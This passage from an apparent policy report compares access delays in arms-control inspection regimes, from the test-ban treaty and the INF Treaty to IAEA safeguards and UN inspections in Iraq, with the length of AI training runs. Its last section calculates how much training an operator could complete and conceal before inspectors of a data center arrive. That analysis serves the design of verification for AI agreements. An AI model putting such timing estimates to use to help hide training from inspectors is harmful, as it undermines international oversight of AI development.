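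Once an inspection has started, its opponents must win a vote to stop it. If exactly 30 of the 51 members approved it, the other 21 need five of the original supporters to change sides. Drilling and the extension still need votes in favour, but 26 rather than the 30 required to approve the inspection.

A faster vote by the Council can leave inspectors less time in the field before their progress report is due, because the report is due 25 days after approval, while fieldwork must begin within nine days of the request. If the Council approves an inspection four days after the request, the latest it can, fieldwork must begin within five days of approval, which leaves at least 20 days before the report. If the Council approves it after only one day, the team may still need the full nine days to begin, which leaves only 17. A quick vote gives inspectors more time in the field only if their aircraft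 and equipment are also ready sooner.

Paragraph 56 of Article IV creates a larger weakness by not requiring any state to accept two inspections at the same time. A state under inspection for one suspicious event could refuse to admit a second team elsewhere until the first had left, which might take months. By then, much of the evidence of a second explosion could be gone.

Within 24 hours of the end of the inspection, the team reviews its preliminary findings with the host state. The host later has 48 hours to comment on the draft report, which then goes to all treaty members. The Council considers whether any state has broken the treaty, and any measure against a violator needs the votes of two thirds of the Council's members, or 34 votes.

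### How the evidence fades

The order of the techniques largely depends on how long each kind of evidence lasts. An underground nuclear explosion leaves a cavity, and the rock around it cracks and settles for some time. Sensitive seismometers can detect these small aftershocks and show the team where to look. After an earthquake, the number of aftershocks per day falls roughly in inverse proportion to the time elapsed, a pattern called Omori's law. If an explosion's aftershocks follow the same pattern, a team would record only about a tenth as many on the twentieth day as on the second.

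Radioactive gases decay at precisely known rates. Xenon-133, which forms when uranium or plutonium atoms split, has a half-life of about 5.25 days, so about 27 per cent remains after ten days. Argon-37, which forms when neutrons from a nuclear explosion strike calcium in the surrounding rock, has a half-life of about 35 days, so 82 per cent remains after ten days.

The next table applies these rates to the treaty's deadlines. It assumes that a state submits its request ten days after the explosion and that every later step takes as long as the treaty permits.

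| Step | Days after the explosion | Xenon-133 left | Argon-37 left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | 10 | 27% | 82% |
| Council decision | 14 | 16% | 76% |
| Team lands | 16 | 12% | 73% |
| Fieldwork begins | 19 | 8% | 69% |
| Progress report due | 39 | 0.6% | 46% |
| 60-day limit | 74 | 0.006% | 23% |
| 130-day limit | 144 | practically none | 6% |

During the Council's four days, about two fifths of the xenon remaining at the time of the request decays, but only about eight per cent of the argon. Far more xenon decays in the ten days before the request, a period that no deadline limits. Argon-37 decays more slowly, so a team with the right detectors could still look for it in the second month.

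The percentages do not measure the chance that inspectors would detect gas, which depends on how much the explosion produced, how much the rock traps and how sensitive the instruments are. Gas can take days or weeks to seep to the surface, so a team that arrived within hours might find none. Nuclear reactors and factories that make medical isotopes also release xenon-133, so a faint trace of it is hard to interpret.

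Inspectors use the techniques reserved for the continuation period to find things that last, such as cavities, rubble and buried metal. Drilling can wait longest, because the solid residue in the cavity stays radioactive for years. The negotiators thus scheduled the urgent, less intrusive work first and the intrusive work after the Council has seen some results. The early evidence disappears on its own, whereas computer records generally last until someone deletes them.

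### Three exercises in 30 years

The CTBTO has no real inspections to learn from, so it relies on exercises. It has held tabletop exercises, practised particular techniques, and organized three large simulations, called Integrated Field Exercises, in Kazakhstan in 2008, Jordan in 2014 and Namibia in 2026. The first two combined several inspection techniques in one operation.

The third integrated field exercise was due to take place in Sri Lanka in 2025 (CTBTO, *Sri Lanka to host next on-site inspection integrated field exercise in 2025*). Sri Lanka was still preparing that January and hoped to earn more than €10 million from it, according to its Ministry of Defence (*Sri Lanka to Host Prominent International Nuclear-Test-Ban Exercise*, 2025). In November, the CTBTO confirmed that Namibia would host the exercise in 2026 instead, in a statement carried by Scoop (*Namibia To Host CTBTO’s Integrated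 Field Exercise In 2026*, 2025). The change lengthened the gap since the exercise in Jordan to twelve years, long enough for many of the people trained there to have moved on.

The exercise began in Namibia's Erongo Region on 10 October 2026 and was due to run until 20 November. About 250 people took part, including outside evaluators and stand-in inspectors nominated by signatory states. The CTBTO had sent about 150 tonnes of equipment, according to Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). The team was based in the coastal town of Swakopmund and searched about 900 square kilometres, close to the treaty's limit. Hartman's *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo* (Namibian Sun, 2026) puts the cost at 150 million Namibian dollars.

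Experts had written the scenario and placed objects in the desert for the team to find. Some participants played the inspectors, while others played the inspected state and the states that had requested the inspection. Floyd told Kommersant that this reveals problems that planners working on paper cannot foresee. No results from Namibia seem to be public yet.

The design works well for practising search methods, teamwork and negotiation with a difficult host, but it is a much weaker test of the deadlines. Part of the equipment travelled to Namibia by sea, which a real team could hardly arrange within six days of a request. The CTBTO had also known the country and the approximate dates for almost a year. A conference abstract, *the gap between On-Site Inspection and Integrated Field Exercise* (2025), accepts that some artificiality is unavoidable, since organizers can choose the location and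 make arrangements in advance.

The perishable evidence is also hard to reproduce. The organizers used no nuclear material and there had been no explosion, so the desert held no fresh xenon and no real aftershocks. They could simulate the readings, but they could not test whether real gas would still be detectable after the delays of a real case.

### Accusations of very small tests

The current accusations concern explosions that may be too small for this system. The treaty bans every nuclear explosion but does not define "nuclear explosion". The nuclear-armed signatories have largely settled on a "zero-yield" standard, which the United States interprets as banning any experiment that starts a self-sustaining, or supercritical, chain reaction. Subcritical experiments, which use conventional explosives on nuclear material without starting such a reaction, are legal.

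Chalmers and Wingo report that the United States asserts Russia has carried out supercritical tests since it announced a moratorium in 1996. By autumn 2026, Washington had also accused China of testing in secret, which China denies. Kommersant added that several states had said over the past year that testing needed to resume and had begun preparing for it. Floyd warned that if one major nuclear power tested, others would probably follow.

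When Floyd was asked whether his organization would know of a secret test, he replied that the monitoring system can detect an explosion equivalent to 500 tons of TNT anywhere in the world. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima was about 30 times as powerful. The system was originally meant to detect explosions of 1,000 tons. Floyd expects it to become more sensitive, but never enough to detect explosions with yields close to zero.

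The seismic network can also detect smaller explosions in many places. The National Academy of Sciences estimated that a state would have to keep an underground test below about 100 tons to be 90 per cent confident of escaping detection. It also judged that an on-site inspection would very probably find evidence of an explosion larger than about 100 tons. On these figures, inspections would be most useful for explosions of roughly 100 to 500 tons, where members might have a suspicious signal but no certainty.

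According to Chalmers and Wingo, an explosion equivalent to a few tens of kilograms of TNT may be enough to confirm that an old weapon design still works. That is thousands of times below the level at which the Academy had confidence in inspections. A state might also violate the treaty by accident. Declassified American intelligence documents describe an experiment in China in 1993 that was meant to have a very low yield and went out of control.

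So the treaty's entry into force would probably not settle the charges against Russia and China, at least if the suspected tests were this small. The accuser would need a place, a time, technical data it was willing to show every member, and 30 votes. The inspectors would probably find little, and the accused state would present that as proof of innocence, much as governments feared in the chemical cases. An inspection would be much more useful against a test of several hundred tons, particularly if the tester had tried to muffle it.

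The treaty does not cover preparations for a test, so a state could not request an inspection merely because another was digging a new tunnel at its test site. Germany, Sweden and others wanted to ban preparations so that inspectors could come before an explosion, but France, Russia and the United States objected that such a ban would be too difficult and expensive to verify.

### Voluntary visits to test sites

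Chalmers and Wingo suggest that nuclear-armed states invite foreign visitors to their test sites, which they can do without waiting for the treaty to enter into force. Satellite images show that Russia, China and the United States each maintain several tunnels that they could use for a test. The images also show new buildings and drilling, but not what they are for. A new tunnel may serve subcritical experiments, and excavation may be part of making an old site safe.

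The proposal starts with what a host can offer most easily. Visitors could look at the site from outside or from the air, and the host could point out in advance which areas have nothing to do with testing. The host could then take them into selected buildings, brief them, answer questions submitted beforehand and show them records, for example to prove that a borehole was drilled to look for minerals.

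Countries have already opened nuclear test sites to visitors. Russia hosted the CTBTO's executive secretary at Novaya Zemlya in 2003. Twenty years later the United States invited a later executive secretary, Robert Floyd, to its Nevada site and, separately, 13 independent experts. In 1995 engineers in Kazakhstan used conventional explosives to destroy a Soviet nuclear device that had been stuck in a test tunnel for about four years. The American and Japanese ambassadors visited the tunnel shortly afterwards, which helped to explain an explosion that could easily have raised suspicion.

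Visits are also much simpler to arrange than inspections, because the two sides only need to agree on a programme. The rules for on-site inspection fill 110 paragraphs of the Protocol, and the CTBTO's test manual had reached 171 pages by 2006.

That simplicity comes from letting the host choose the date, the route and the people who answer questions. Visits can therefore reassure others that a state is innocent, but they are unlikely to expose a violation. They are a reasonable substitute for an inspection when the suspicion rests on a misread satellite photograph, but a poor one when a state has already tested, because it can wait until the short-lived gases have decayed before inviting anyone.

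Sampling would make visits more demanding. Detailed analysis of radioactive traces can distinguish a recent test from tests before 1996, but it can also reveal secrets about the design of the older weapons. Even a host country that has complied with the treaty therefore has good reason to refuse sampling.

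## Short-notice inspections that states did use

Inspectors have made well over a thousand visits at short notice or none under arrangements other than the two global treaties. Their record helps to show whether the chemical treaty's challenge inspection has gone unused because of its five-day access delay or because requesting one involves an accusation. If the delay was the obstacle, states should have used faster inspections, including those that involve an accusation. If the accusation was the obstacle, they should have used only inspections without one, whatever the deadlines.

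### Ten hours under the INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Under the text in the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (1987), each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for another five. Each side could make 185 in total and did not have to give a reason for any of them.

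The inspecting side gave at least 16 hours' notice before its team landed, naming the point of entry but not the site. The team leader named the site between four and 24 hours after the team arrived in the country, and the following limits ran from that moment.

| Hours after the host learns the site | Latest time for |
|---|---|
| 1 | the host to stop missiles, launchers and their equipment from leaving |
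| 9 | the team to reach the site |
| 10 | the briefing to end and the inspection to begin |
| 34 | the inspection to end, unless the host agrees to up to eight more hours |
| 38 | the team to complete its report, at the site |

The access delay was therefore at most ten hours, compared with up to 120 under the chemical treaty. For at least 20 hours, the host knew that inspectors were coming but not which site they would visit. It could narrow down the region, because the team had to land at the point of entry closest to the site, which in the Soviet Union meant either Moscow or Irkutsk. But it could not empty every base in half the country in case the team picked one of them.

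The two governments had settled in advance several things that take up time in a challenge inspection. They had exchanged site diagrams, so they did not have to negotiate a perimeter. The host had to stop treaty-limited items from leaving, whereas a host under the Chemical Weapons Convention only has to record the traffic. Once the inspection began, no vehicle big enough to carry a missile, a launcher or their equipment could leave until the inspectors had checked it.

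A size rule also replaced most of the bargaining over secrets. Inspectors could look inside any building, container or vehicle large enough to hold a banned item, but could only view and measure anything smaller from the outside. If they wanted a photograph, their escort took it with the inspectors' instant camera, and each side kept a print. A size rule suits a missile some 16 metres long, but would not have worked for a nerve agent because it can be hidden in a container as small as a flask.

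Both sides used their inspection rights heavily. Over 13 years the United States carried out 851 inspections and the Soviet Union and its successors 540, according to the U.S. State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001). These totals include the initial checks of all 164 declared facilities (133 Soviet and 31 American) and visits to watch missiles being destroyed. Short-notice inspections under the quota could have made up at most 22 per cent of the American total and 34 per cent of the Soviet total.

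The quota covered only declared and formerly declared sites. In 1990 it emerged that the Soviet Union had supplied SS-23 missiles, a type the treaty banned, to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria, and had not included them in its declaration. Moscow maintained that it had transferred the missiles before the treaty was signed and no longer owned them. Inspecting the listed bases, however often, would not have revealed them.

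The treaty also contained a short-notice check that needed no inspectors. For up to three years, either side could pick one of the other's bases for longer-range mobile missiles and ask to see the missiles there. Within six hours, the host had to open the roofs of the launcher shelters and move the missiles, on their launchers, into the open. It had to leave them there until twelve hours after the request so that the other side's satellites could photograph them. Each side could ask up to six times a year.

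### Inspectors who lived at the factory gate

The INF Treaty made notice unnecessary at two factories by stationing inspectors there continuously. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk assembled a permitted long-range missile with a stage that looked like part of the banned SS-20, and satellite images could not show which missile was in a closed canister leaving the plant. The treaty let up to 30 American inspectors live beside the plant and watch what came out. Soviet inspectors did the same at Magna, Utah, where an American company had made motors for the banned Pershing II.

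The host had to send every vehicle that could hold an intermediate-range missile, or its longest stage, through a single gate with one road and one railway line. Sensors monitored at most two other exits. The host declared each large shipment before it reached the gate. The inspectors could weigh and measure the vehicle, and if the host declared a missile, they could take an image of the canister's contents. Eight times a year they could have a canister opened. They had no right to enter the factory.

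Stationing inspectors permanently at a site closes the gap between notice and access there, and some proposals for data centers use the same approach. But it takes a lot of staff time per site, and the resident team at Votkinsk could learn nothing about factories elsewhere. The exchange was also less equal than it looked, because the Americans were monitoring a working assembly line while the Soviet inspectors were monitoring a plant that had stopped making the missile in question.

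The inspections ended on schedule on 31 May 2001, although the ban on the missiles was permanent. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States left the treaty over the dispute. Neither side had had the right to inspect since 2001, and even the old inspection quota would have been of limited help, because it applied only to the sites on the 1987 list.

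### New START: full use, then none

New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, kept the quota system. Each side could make 18 inspections a year. Ten were at bases for deployed missiles, submarines and bombers, and the other eight were mostly at places such as storage sites, repair shops and test ranges. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, on-site inspections under such treaties are used to confirm information the two sides have already given each other.

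The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation compared New START, which allowed 18 inspections a year at 35 Russian sites, with the earlier START I, which allowed 28 at 70 sites. That is 0.51 inspections per site each year under New START and 0.40 under START I, an increase of less than 30 per cent. The Center quotes Admiral Mullen's claim that New START allowed almost twice as many inspections per facility. This is true only if each inspection of a base under New START counts as two, on the grounds that it checked what had taken two visits under START I.

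New START's deadlines were more relaxed than the INF Treaty's. A side gave at least 32 hours' notice of its team's arrival, in working hours, and the team named the site within four hours of landing. The host then had 24 hours to bring the team there. *New START ABA*, an American article-by-article analysis of the treaty, attributes this limit to the need for safe transport and the wish to reduce late arrivals caused by weather or other travel problems. This suggests that negotiators with long experience of short-notice inspection chose to give up some speed, presumably because a host cannot do much to hide a missile silo in a day.

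They guarded more carefully against a team arriving at a base and finding little there. Once the team had named a base, the host had to say how many missiles or bombers were present. If fewer than 50 per cent of the base's land-based missiles, 30 per cent of its submarine missiles or 70 per cent of its bombers were there, the team could pick another base served by the same point of entry, or go home without using any of its quota.

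The United States and Russia carried out 328 inspections under New START, by the State Department's count, before suspending them in March 2020 because of the pandemic. The treaty allowed 36 a year, or 324 over nine full years, so they used nearly all the inspections it allowed.

New START inspections never resumed. The treaty let a party temporarily exempt a facility in exceptional circumstances, and the parties had agreed that exemptions should be infrequent. *New START ABA* gives the examples of an air base supporting a military operation and a site damaged in a natural disaster. In August 2022 Russia used the clause to exempt all its facilities at once, arguing that Western sanctions on flights and visas kept its own inspectors from travelling. The United States tried to restart inspections that year, but Russia refused, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. In February 2023 Vladimir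 Putin suspended the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Russia had offered to keep observing the treaty's main limits for another year, and that the United States let the offer lapse without an answer. Accepting the offer would not have brought inspections, because it covered only the numerical limits, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The same article quotes an assessment that Russia may have slightly exceeded the limit on deployed warheads for parts of 2024. On-site inspections might have allowed the United States to determine whether Russia had done so.

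### Nuclear safeguards: 24 hours or two

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to make them. Until the 1990s, its inspectors mostly visited declared facilities to check their accounts of nuclear material. In 1991, after the Gulf War, they learned that Iraq had built up a large secret nuclear weapons programme that the annual inspections of its declared sites had almost entirely missed (Kerr and Nikitin, 2017).

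In 1997 the Agency's members responded with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary addition to a state's existing safeguards agreement. By March 2023, 141 states had one in force, according to the IAEA. It introduced "complementary access", which lets inspectors visit places where they have no accounts to check, either to make sure that nothing undeclared is happening or to clear up a question about the state's declaration. They must give at least 24 hours' notice for most visits. Inspectors who are already at a nuclear site for an inspection or to check its design need to give only two hours' notice to visit any other place on that site, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2021). The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards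 Agreements* notes that the notice can be even shorter in exceptional circumstances.

Complementary access covers more locations than the missile treaties did. With 24 hours' notice, inspectors can ask to visit any location, declared or not, though at undeclared ones they can essentially only take environmental samples. A state that cannot admit them must try to satisfy them another way, such as at a neighbouring location. In recent years the Agency has made on the order of a hundred such visits a year, mostly to declared locations.

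Uranium enrichment plants are also subject to short-notice inspections. These plants raise the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction, to around five per cent for ordinary power stations and around 90 per cent for bombs. A gas centrifuge plant can switch from one to the other by changing the connections between groups of centrifuges, called cascades. In the early 1980s, a group of countries with centrifuge technology agreed with the inspectorates on "limited frequency unannounced access". Inspectors can arrive unannounced a limited number of times a year, and the operator must let them into the cascade hall within two hours.

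A two-hour limit gives an operator enough time to cover up trade secrets but not enough to undo a change in the pipework. The limit therefore reflects both how long an innocent operator needs to prepare and how long a guilty one would need to hide a violation. The 108 hours in the Chemical Weapons Convention do not appear to be based on such a comparison.

Unannounced inspections have uncovered a discrepancy at least once. In January 2023 inspectors made an unannounced visit to Fordow, an Iranian enrichment plant inside a mountain, and found that Iran had connected two cascades differently from the way it had declared. Samples taken the next day contained particles enriched to nearly 84 per cent, well above the 60 per cent that Iran said it was producing. Iran attributed the particles to unintended fluctuations. The samples could not show whether this was true, but without the visit nobody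 outside Iran would have known about the cascade change or the particles.

### Iraq: no notice at all

In April 1991, after a coalition led by the United States had driven Iraq's army out of Kuwait, the UN Security Council made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire. Resolution 687 set up a UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, and made the IAEA responsible for nuclear weapons. Inspectors could go anywhere in Iraq without notice. Sanctions, which blocked most of Iraq's oil exports, were to stay until Iraq complied.

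Within weeks Iraq was obstructing inspectors who tried to use this right. In late June 1991 an IAEA team asked to enter a barracks at Abu Ghraib, near Baghdad, where American intelligence had spotted suspicious equipment. Iraqi officers kept the inspectors out for about three days, and by the time they got in, the equipment was gone. On 28 June the team arrived unannounced at a military site near Fallujah. While guards held them at the gate, inspectors saw a convoy of trucks leaving by another exit. They chased the convoy and photographed it, and Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads.

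The trucks were carrying calutrons, machines that use huge electromagnets to separate uranium isotopes. On 7 July Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme. At Abu Ghraib, inspectors had given no notice, but Iraq delayed their access for days, long enough to clear the site. At Fallujah, Iraq exposed the evidence by moving it, but only because the equipment was too big to remove unseen and someone was watching the back of the site.

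In September 1991, an IAEA team in Baghdad found documents on Iraq's nuclear weapons programme. Iraqi officials took some of them back, and when the team refused to hand over the rest, the officials held the inspectors in a car park for four days. The inspectors slept in their vehicles and read the documents out over a satellite phone until the Iraqis let them go.

Even Iraq later won some of the protections that the chemical treaty gives every member. In 1996 it obtained special procedures for inspections of sites it called sensitive. In February 1998 it agreed with the UN Secretary-General that diplomats would accompany inspectors to eight presidential compounds. Iraq cut off most cooperation later that year. UNSCOM withdrew in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and for almost four years no UN inspector searched for banned weapons in Iraq.

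Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 under a new Security Council resolution, 1441, while an American invasion force gathered nearby. In less than four months UNMOVIC, the successor to UNSCOM, made 731 inspections, more than six a day, at 411 sites, 88 of which had not been inspected before. In February 2003 its head, Hans Blix, told the Council that Iraq had almost always let the teams in promptly and that there was no convincing evidence that it had known in advance where they were going.

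This is probably the closest anyone has come to inspection at any time and any place. The inspectors found some missiles that broke the range limit, but no stocks of chemical or biological weapons. The United States and Britain took this as a sign that Iraq was hiding them well, and invaded in March. Their own search teams later found only old, leftover chemical munitions. The inspections had been fast enough and had pointed to the right answer, but the American and British governments were no longer willing to accept a negative finding.

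### Special inspections, the accusation-based counterpart

For suspicious cases, the IAEA can request a special inspection, a power older than the Additional Protocol. The Agency itself, rather than a rival government, makes the request when the information a state has provided is not enough for the Agency to do its job. The inspection may extend beyond the places inspectors normally see. The notice period has no fixed number of hours, but the Agency must first consult the state and then give notice "as promptly as possible". If they cannot agree, the Agency's Board of Governors can declare the matter essential and urgent and require the state to act.

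The only clear case of a completed special inspection took place in Romania in 1992, at Romania's request. The government that replaced the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu told the IAEA that his regime had secretly separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium in 1985, and inspectors confirmed this. The amount was tiny compared with the several kilograms a bomb needs, and the new leaders were reporting on the old ones, so the inspection didn't implicate anyone still in office.

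Samples from North Korea did not match its account of how much plutonium it had separated, and American satellite images showed two sites at Yongbyon that looked like hidden stores for the waste. On 9 February 1993 the IAEA, which Blix then headed, asked for a special inspection of both. North Korea refused, calling them military sites unconnected with its nuclear work. The Board gave it a month to comply, but on 12 March, before the month was up, North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which obliged it to accept inspectors.

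North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in June 1993. A 1994 deal with the United States postponed the question of the two sites the IAEA had asked to inspect to a later stage that was never reached, and inspectors never examined them. The IAEA has not demanded a special inspection since. When Syria refused to let inspectors return to Dair Alzour, where Israel had bombed what the IAEA later judged was very likely a reactor, several commentators urged the agency to demand one. It did not, and in 2011 its Board found Syria in breach of its obligations without a special inspection.

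### Speed or accusation

The table sets these inspections beside the two treaty procedures that states have never used.

| Inspection | Trigger | Time from naming the site to access | Carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF short-notice | yearly quota | 10 hours at most | up to 185 by each side |
| New START | yearly quota | 24 hours at most to reach the site | 328 by both sides together |
| IAEA complementary access | the Agency's choice | notice of 24 hours, or 2 on a site under inspection | on the order of 100 a year |
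| UN inspections in Iraq | Security Council mandate | none on paper, sometimes days | 731 by UNMOVIC alone |
| IAEA special inspection | the Agency's doubts about a state | no fixed limit | 1, by invitation |
| Chemical challenge inspection | another member's accusation | up to 120 hours with the shortest notice | 0 |
| Test-ban on-site inspection | a suspicious event and 30 votes | up to almost nine days | 0, treaty not in force |

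Three comparisons suggest that accusation explains the pattern better than speed does, even though the inspections that states used were nearly all faster than the ones they didn't.

North Korea is the clearest case where a two-hour deadline would have made no difference. The evidence at Yongbyon was radioactive waste, which would have lasted for decades, so the IAEA could wait a month or even a year without losing it. The government had also decided not to let the inspectors in at all.

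Iran accepted routine short-notice visits but delayed access when inspectors were investigating a suspected violation. While Iran was applying the Additional Protocol, inspectors regularly visited declared locations at 24 hours' notice or less. In January 2020 they used the same right, with the same deadline, to request access to two undeclared locations where they suspected past nuclear work. Iran kept them out until August and September, after the Board had passed a resolution against Iran. Samples from the two locations still contained traces of processed uranium, so the delay of more than seven months did not destroy the evidence.

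The third comparison is the Chemical Weapons Convention. With the shortest notice allowed, challenge inspectors can be inside most declared sites within 39 hours of notification, which is not much slower than under New START. Members have let inspectors into many of these sites for routine visits, but none has requested a challenge inspection at one.

Accusation does not always prevent inspection. UNSCOM made hundreds of inspection visits in Iraq, all of them based on suspicion. The Security Council had already accused the country as a whole, so UNSCOM did not need a government to make a new accusation each time it wanted to inspect a site. The Executive Council's 2013 decision on Syria worked in much the same way. Governments seem to be deterred by having to accuse another state by name, one site at a time, and answer for the result.

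Quota inspections differ from challenge inspections in more than the lack of accusation, so the comparison cannot show which difference led states to use them. A quota inspection lapses if it isn't used by the end of the year, which encourages states to use it. It needs no decision by a foreign minister, and both superpowers set up agencies whose whole job was to send and receive inspection teams. A challenge inspection has none of these advantages. If every member of the chemical treaty had two challenge inspections a year to use as it liked, states might start requesting them, and a request might then seem less like an accusation. This is a guess, because no state has tried such a quota for undeclared sites.

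Quotas also lasted only as long as both governments wanted them. Russia stopped New START inspections by using an exemption clause that was not meant for that purpose. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, and in July 2025, after Israeli and American air strikes on its nuclear sites, it passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. In each case inspectors lost access when relations were at their worst and the other side most wanted information. The right to a challenge inspection does not expire with a quota, but a state that ignores its obligations could refuse those inspectors too.

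The two most-used models also come from unusual relationships. The United States and the Soviet Union had comparable arsenals and each could inspect the other, so either could punish obstruction by refusing inspections of its own sites. That gives little protection to a state that has no interest in inspecting its opponent, and it is hard to reproduce among 193 members of very different strength. Iraq had lost a war and was under sanctions, and in 2002 it was facing an invasion. A government under that much pressure will let inspectors into a palace within an hour. No major power has ever accepted such terms, and a permanent member of the Security Council could have vetoed any resolution imposing them on it.

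## Inspection deadlines measured against AI training runs

No inspectors have tried a challenge inspection of a data center, so calculation is the only way to judge whether the deadlines in existing treaties would work for one. At an undeclared site, the Chemical Weapons Convention allows access to be delayed for 120 hours when inspectors give the shortest notice, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty allows a delay of almost nine days. During that time, the operator can keep the data center running, then stop the work and delete the traces before inspectors enter.

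### How long training takes

In pre-training, a large model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Developers then refine the model in post-training, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, lists training runs of 95 days for OpenAI's GPT-4, 100 days for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 89 days for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and 90 days for xAI's Grok 3. Grok 3 needed about 17 times as many operations as GPT-4, so xAI must have done far more computation each day. The best-known runs have continued to last about three months, but the time needed for a run of any given size has fallen sharply.

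Across a larger set of leading language models, Epoch AI finds that run length has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It also argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer who started later would have better chips and methods. It estimates that runs will reach this limit around May 2027, but possibly as early as 2025 or as late as 2029. *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”*, a blog post from a 2023 mentorship programme that Epoch researchers took part in, questions whether developers plan this way, noting that the average run in its data used chips that were two and a half years out of date. It also warns that inspectors who visited data centers periodically might struggle to catch a run that finishes quickly enough.

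The shortest feasible training run matters more for inspection than the longest sensible one, because a developer hiding a run would want to finish it quickly. Some large models already take only weeks to train. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a model with about a trillion weights, about 35 billion of them active at a time. The company pre-trained it on 30 trillion tokens (fragments of text) with 8,192 Nvidia GB200 chips. A common rule of thumb, six operations per active weight per token, gives a total of about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. At the 20 per cent of peak speed that the company reports, the main phase would take about 18 days without interruptions.

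Later stages of training can be much shorter and need far fewer chips. The table gives figures from three developers' papers, *MiniMax-M1* (2025), *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) and *EngGPT2* (2026), and also lists some longer runs. "Over" means that a stage starting when the host received notice would end before the inspectors got in.

| Run or stage | Chips | Length | 120 hours as a share | Nine days as a share |
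|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | not listed | 95 days | 5% | 9% |
| Grok 3 | not listed | 90 days | 6% | 10% |
| EngGPT2, pre-training | up to 512 | 23 days | 22% | 39% |
| MiniMax-M1, reinforcement learning | 512 | up to 21 days | 24% | 43% |
| Microsoft's model, main pre-training | 8,192 | about 18 days | 28% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, reinforcement learning | 512 | 198 hours | 61% | over |
| EngGPT2, mid-training | 64 | 7 days | 71% | over |
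| DeepSeek-R1, final training | 512 | 80 hours | over | over |
| EngGPT2, long-context training | up to 512 | 20 hours | over | over |

DeepSeek's 80-hour reinforcement learning stage is the hardest case for inspectors. It started from a pre-trained model and produced a well-known reasoning model on 64 servers of eight chips each. If chips run at 5 to 20 per cent of their peak speed during reinforcement learning, as Epoch AI assumes, the stage took at most 3 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of Grok 3's total. A limit on the size of training runs would not cover it, and inspectors would not arrive before it ended under either treaty's timetable.

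Studies of AI verification mostly exclude such small runs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers only the use of thousands of chips for several months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concentrates on pre-training but adds that governments may later need to cover post-training.

### How much computing fits into the delay

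Take a cluster of 100,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that xAI used for Grok 4. Each can perform about 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. Suppose the cluster runs at 40 per cent of that speed. In a day of 86,400 seconds it then performs

100,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

That comes to 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP in 120 hours, a little less than the 2.1 × 10^25 that Epoch estimates for GPT-4. It comes to 3.1 × 10^25 in nine days, about one and a half times that estimate.

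A larger run is a better yardstick for today's models. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Larger runs have probably taken place since, because the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Developers often keep these compute figures secret, as the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) notes.

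The cluster of 100,000 chips would need about 146 days for a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Ten times as many chips would need about 15 days if they worked as efficiently. The table also includes two shorter access delays from earlier treaties.

| Access delay | FLOP on 100,000 chips | Share of a 5 × 10^26 run, 100,000 chips | Share of the same run, 1 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours (INF Treaty) | 1.4 × 10^24 | 0.3% | 3% |
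| 39 hours (most declared chemical sites) | 5.6 × 10^24 | 1% | 11% |
| 120 hours (undeclared chemical site) | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3% | 34% |
| Nine days (test-ban treaty) | 3.1 × 10^25 | 6% | 62% |

The 146 days can be roughly checked against a separate Epoch AI estimate that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, or about 102 days on 100,000 chips. Together, Epoch's two estimates imply that the chips ran at about 57 per cent of their 16-bit peak, which seems high. Epoch warns that both estimates rest on vague public statements by xAI. If 102 days is right, 120 hours is 5 per cent of the run instead of 3 per cent, which changes little.

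The assumed efficiency of 40 per cent is generous to the operator. Epoch assumes 15 to 35 per cent for pre-training, and Microsoft AI worked hard to keep its own figure above 20. At 20 per cent, the cluster would do only 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP in 120 hours. The large run would take 293 days on 100,000 chips or 29 days on a million, so 120 hours would be 2 or 17 per cent of the run, respectively. Lower efficiency therefore helps the inspectors. The number of chips matters more, however, because it can change the result by a factor of ten or more, while realistic changes in efficiency change it by a factor of two or three.

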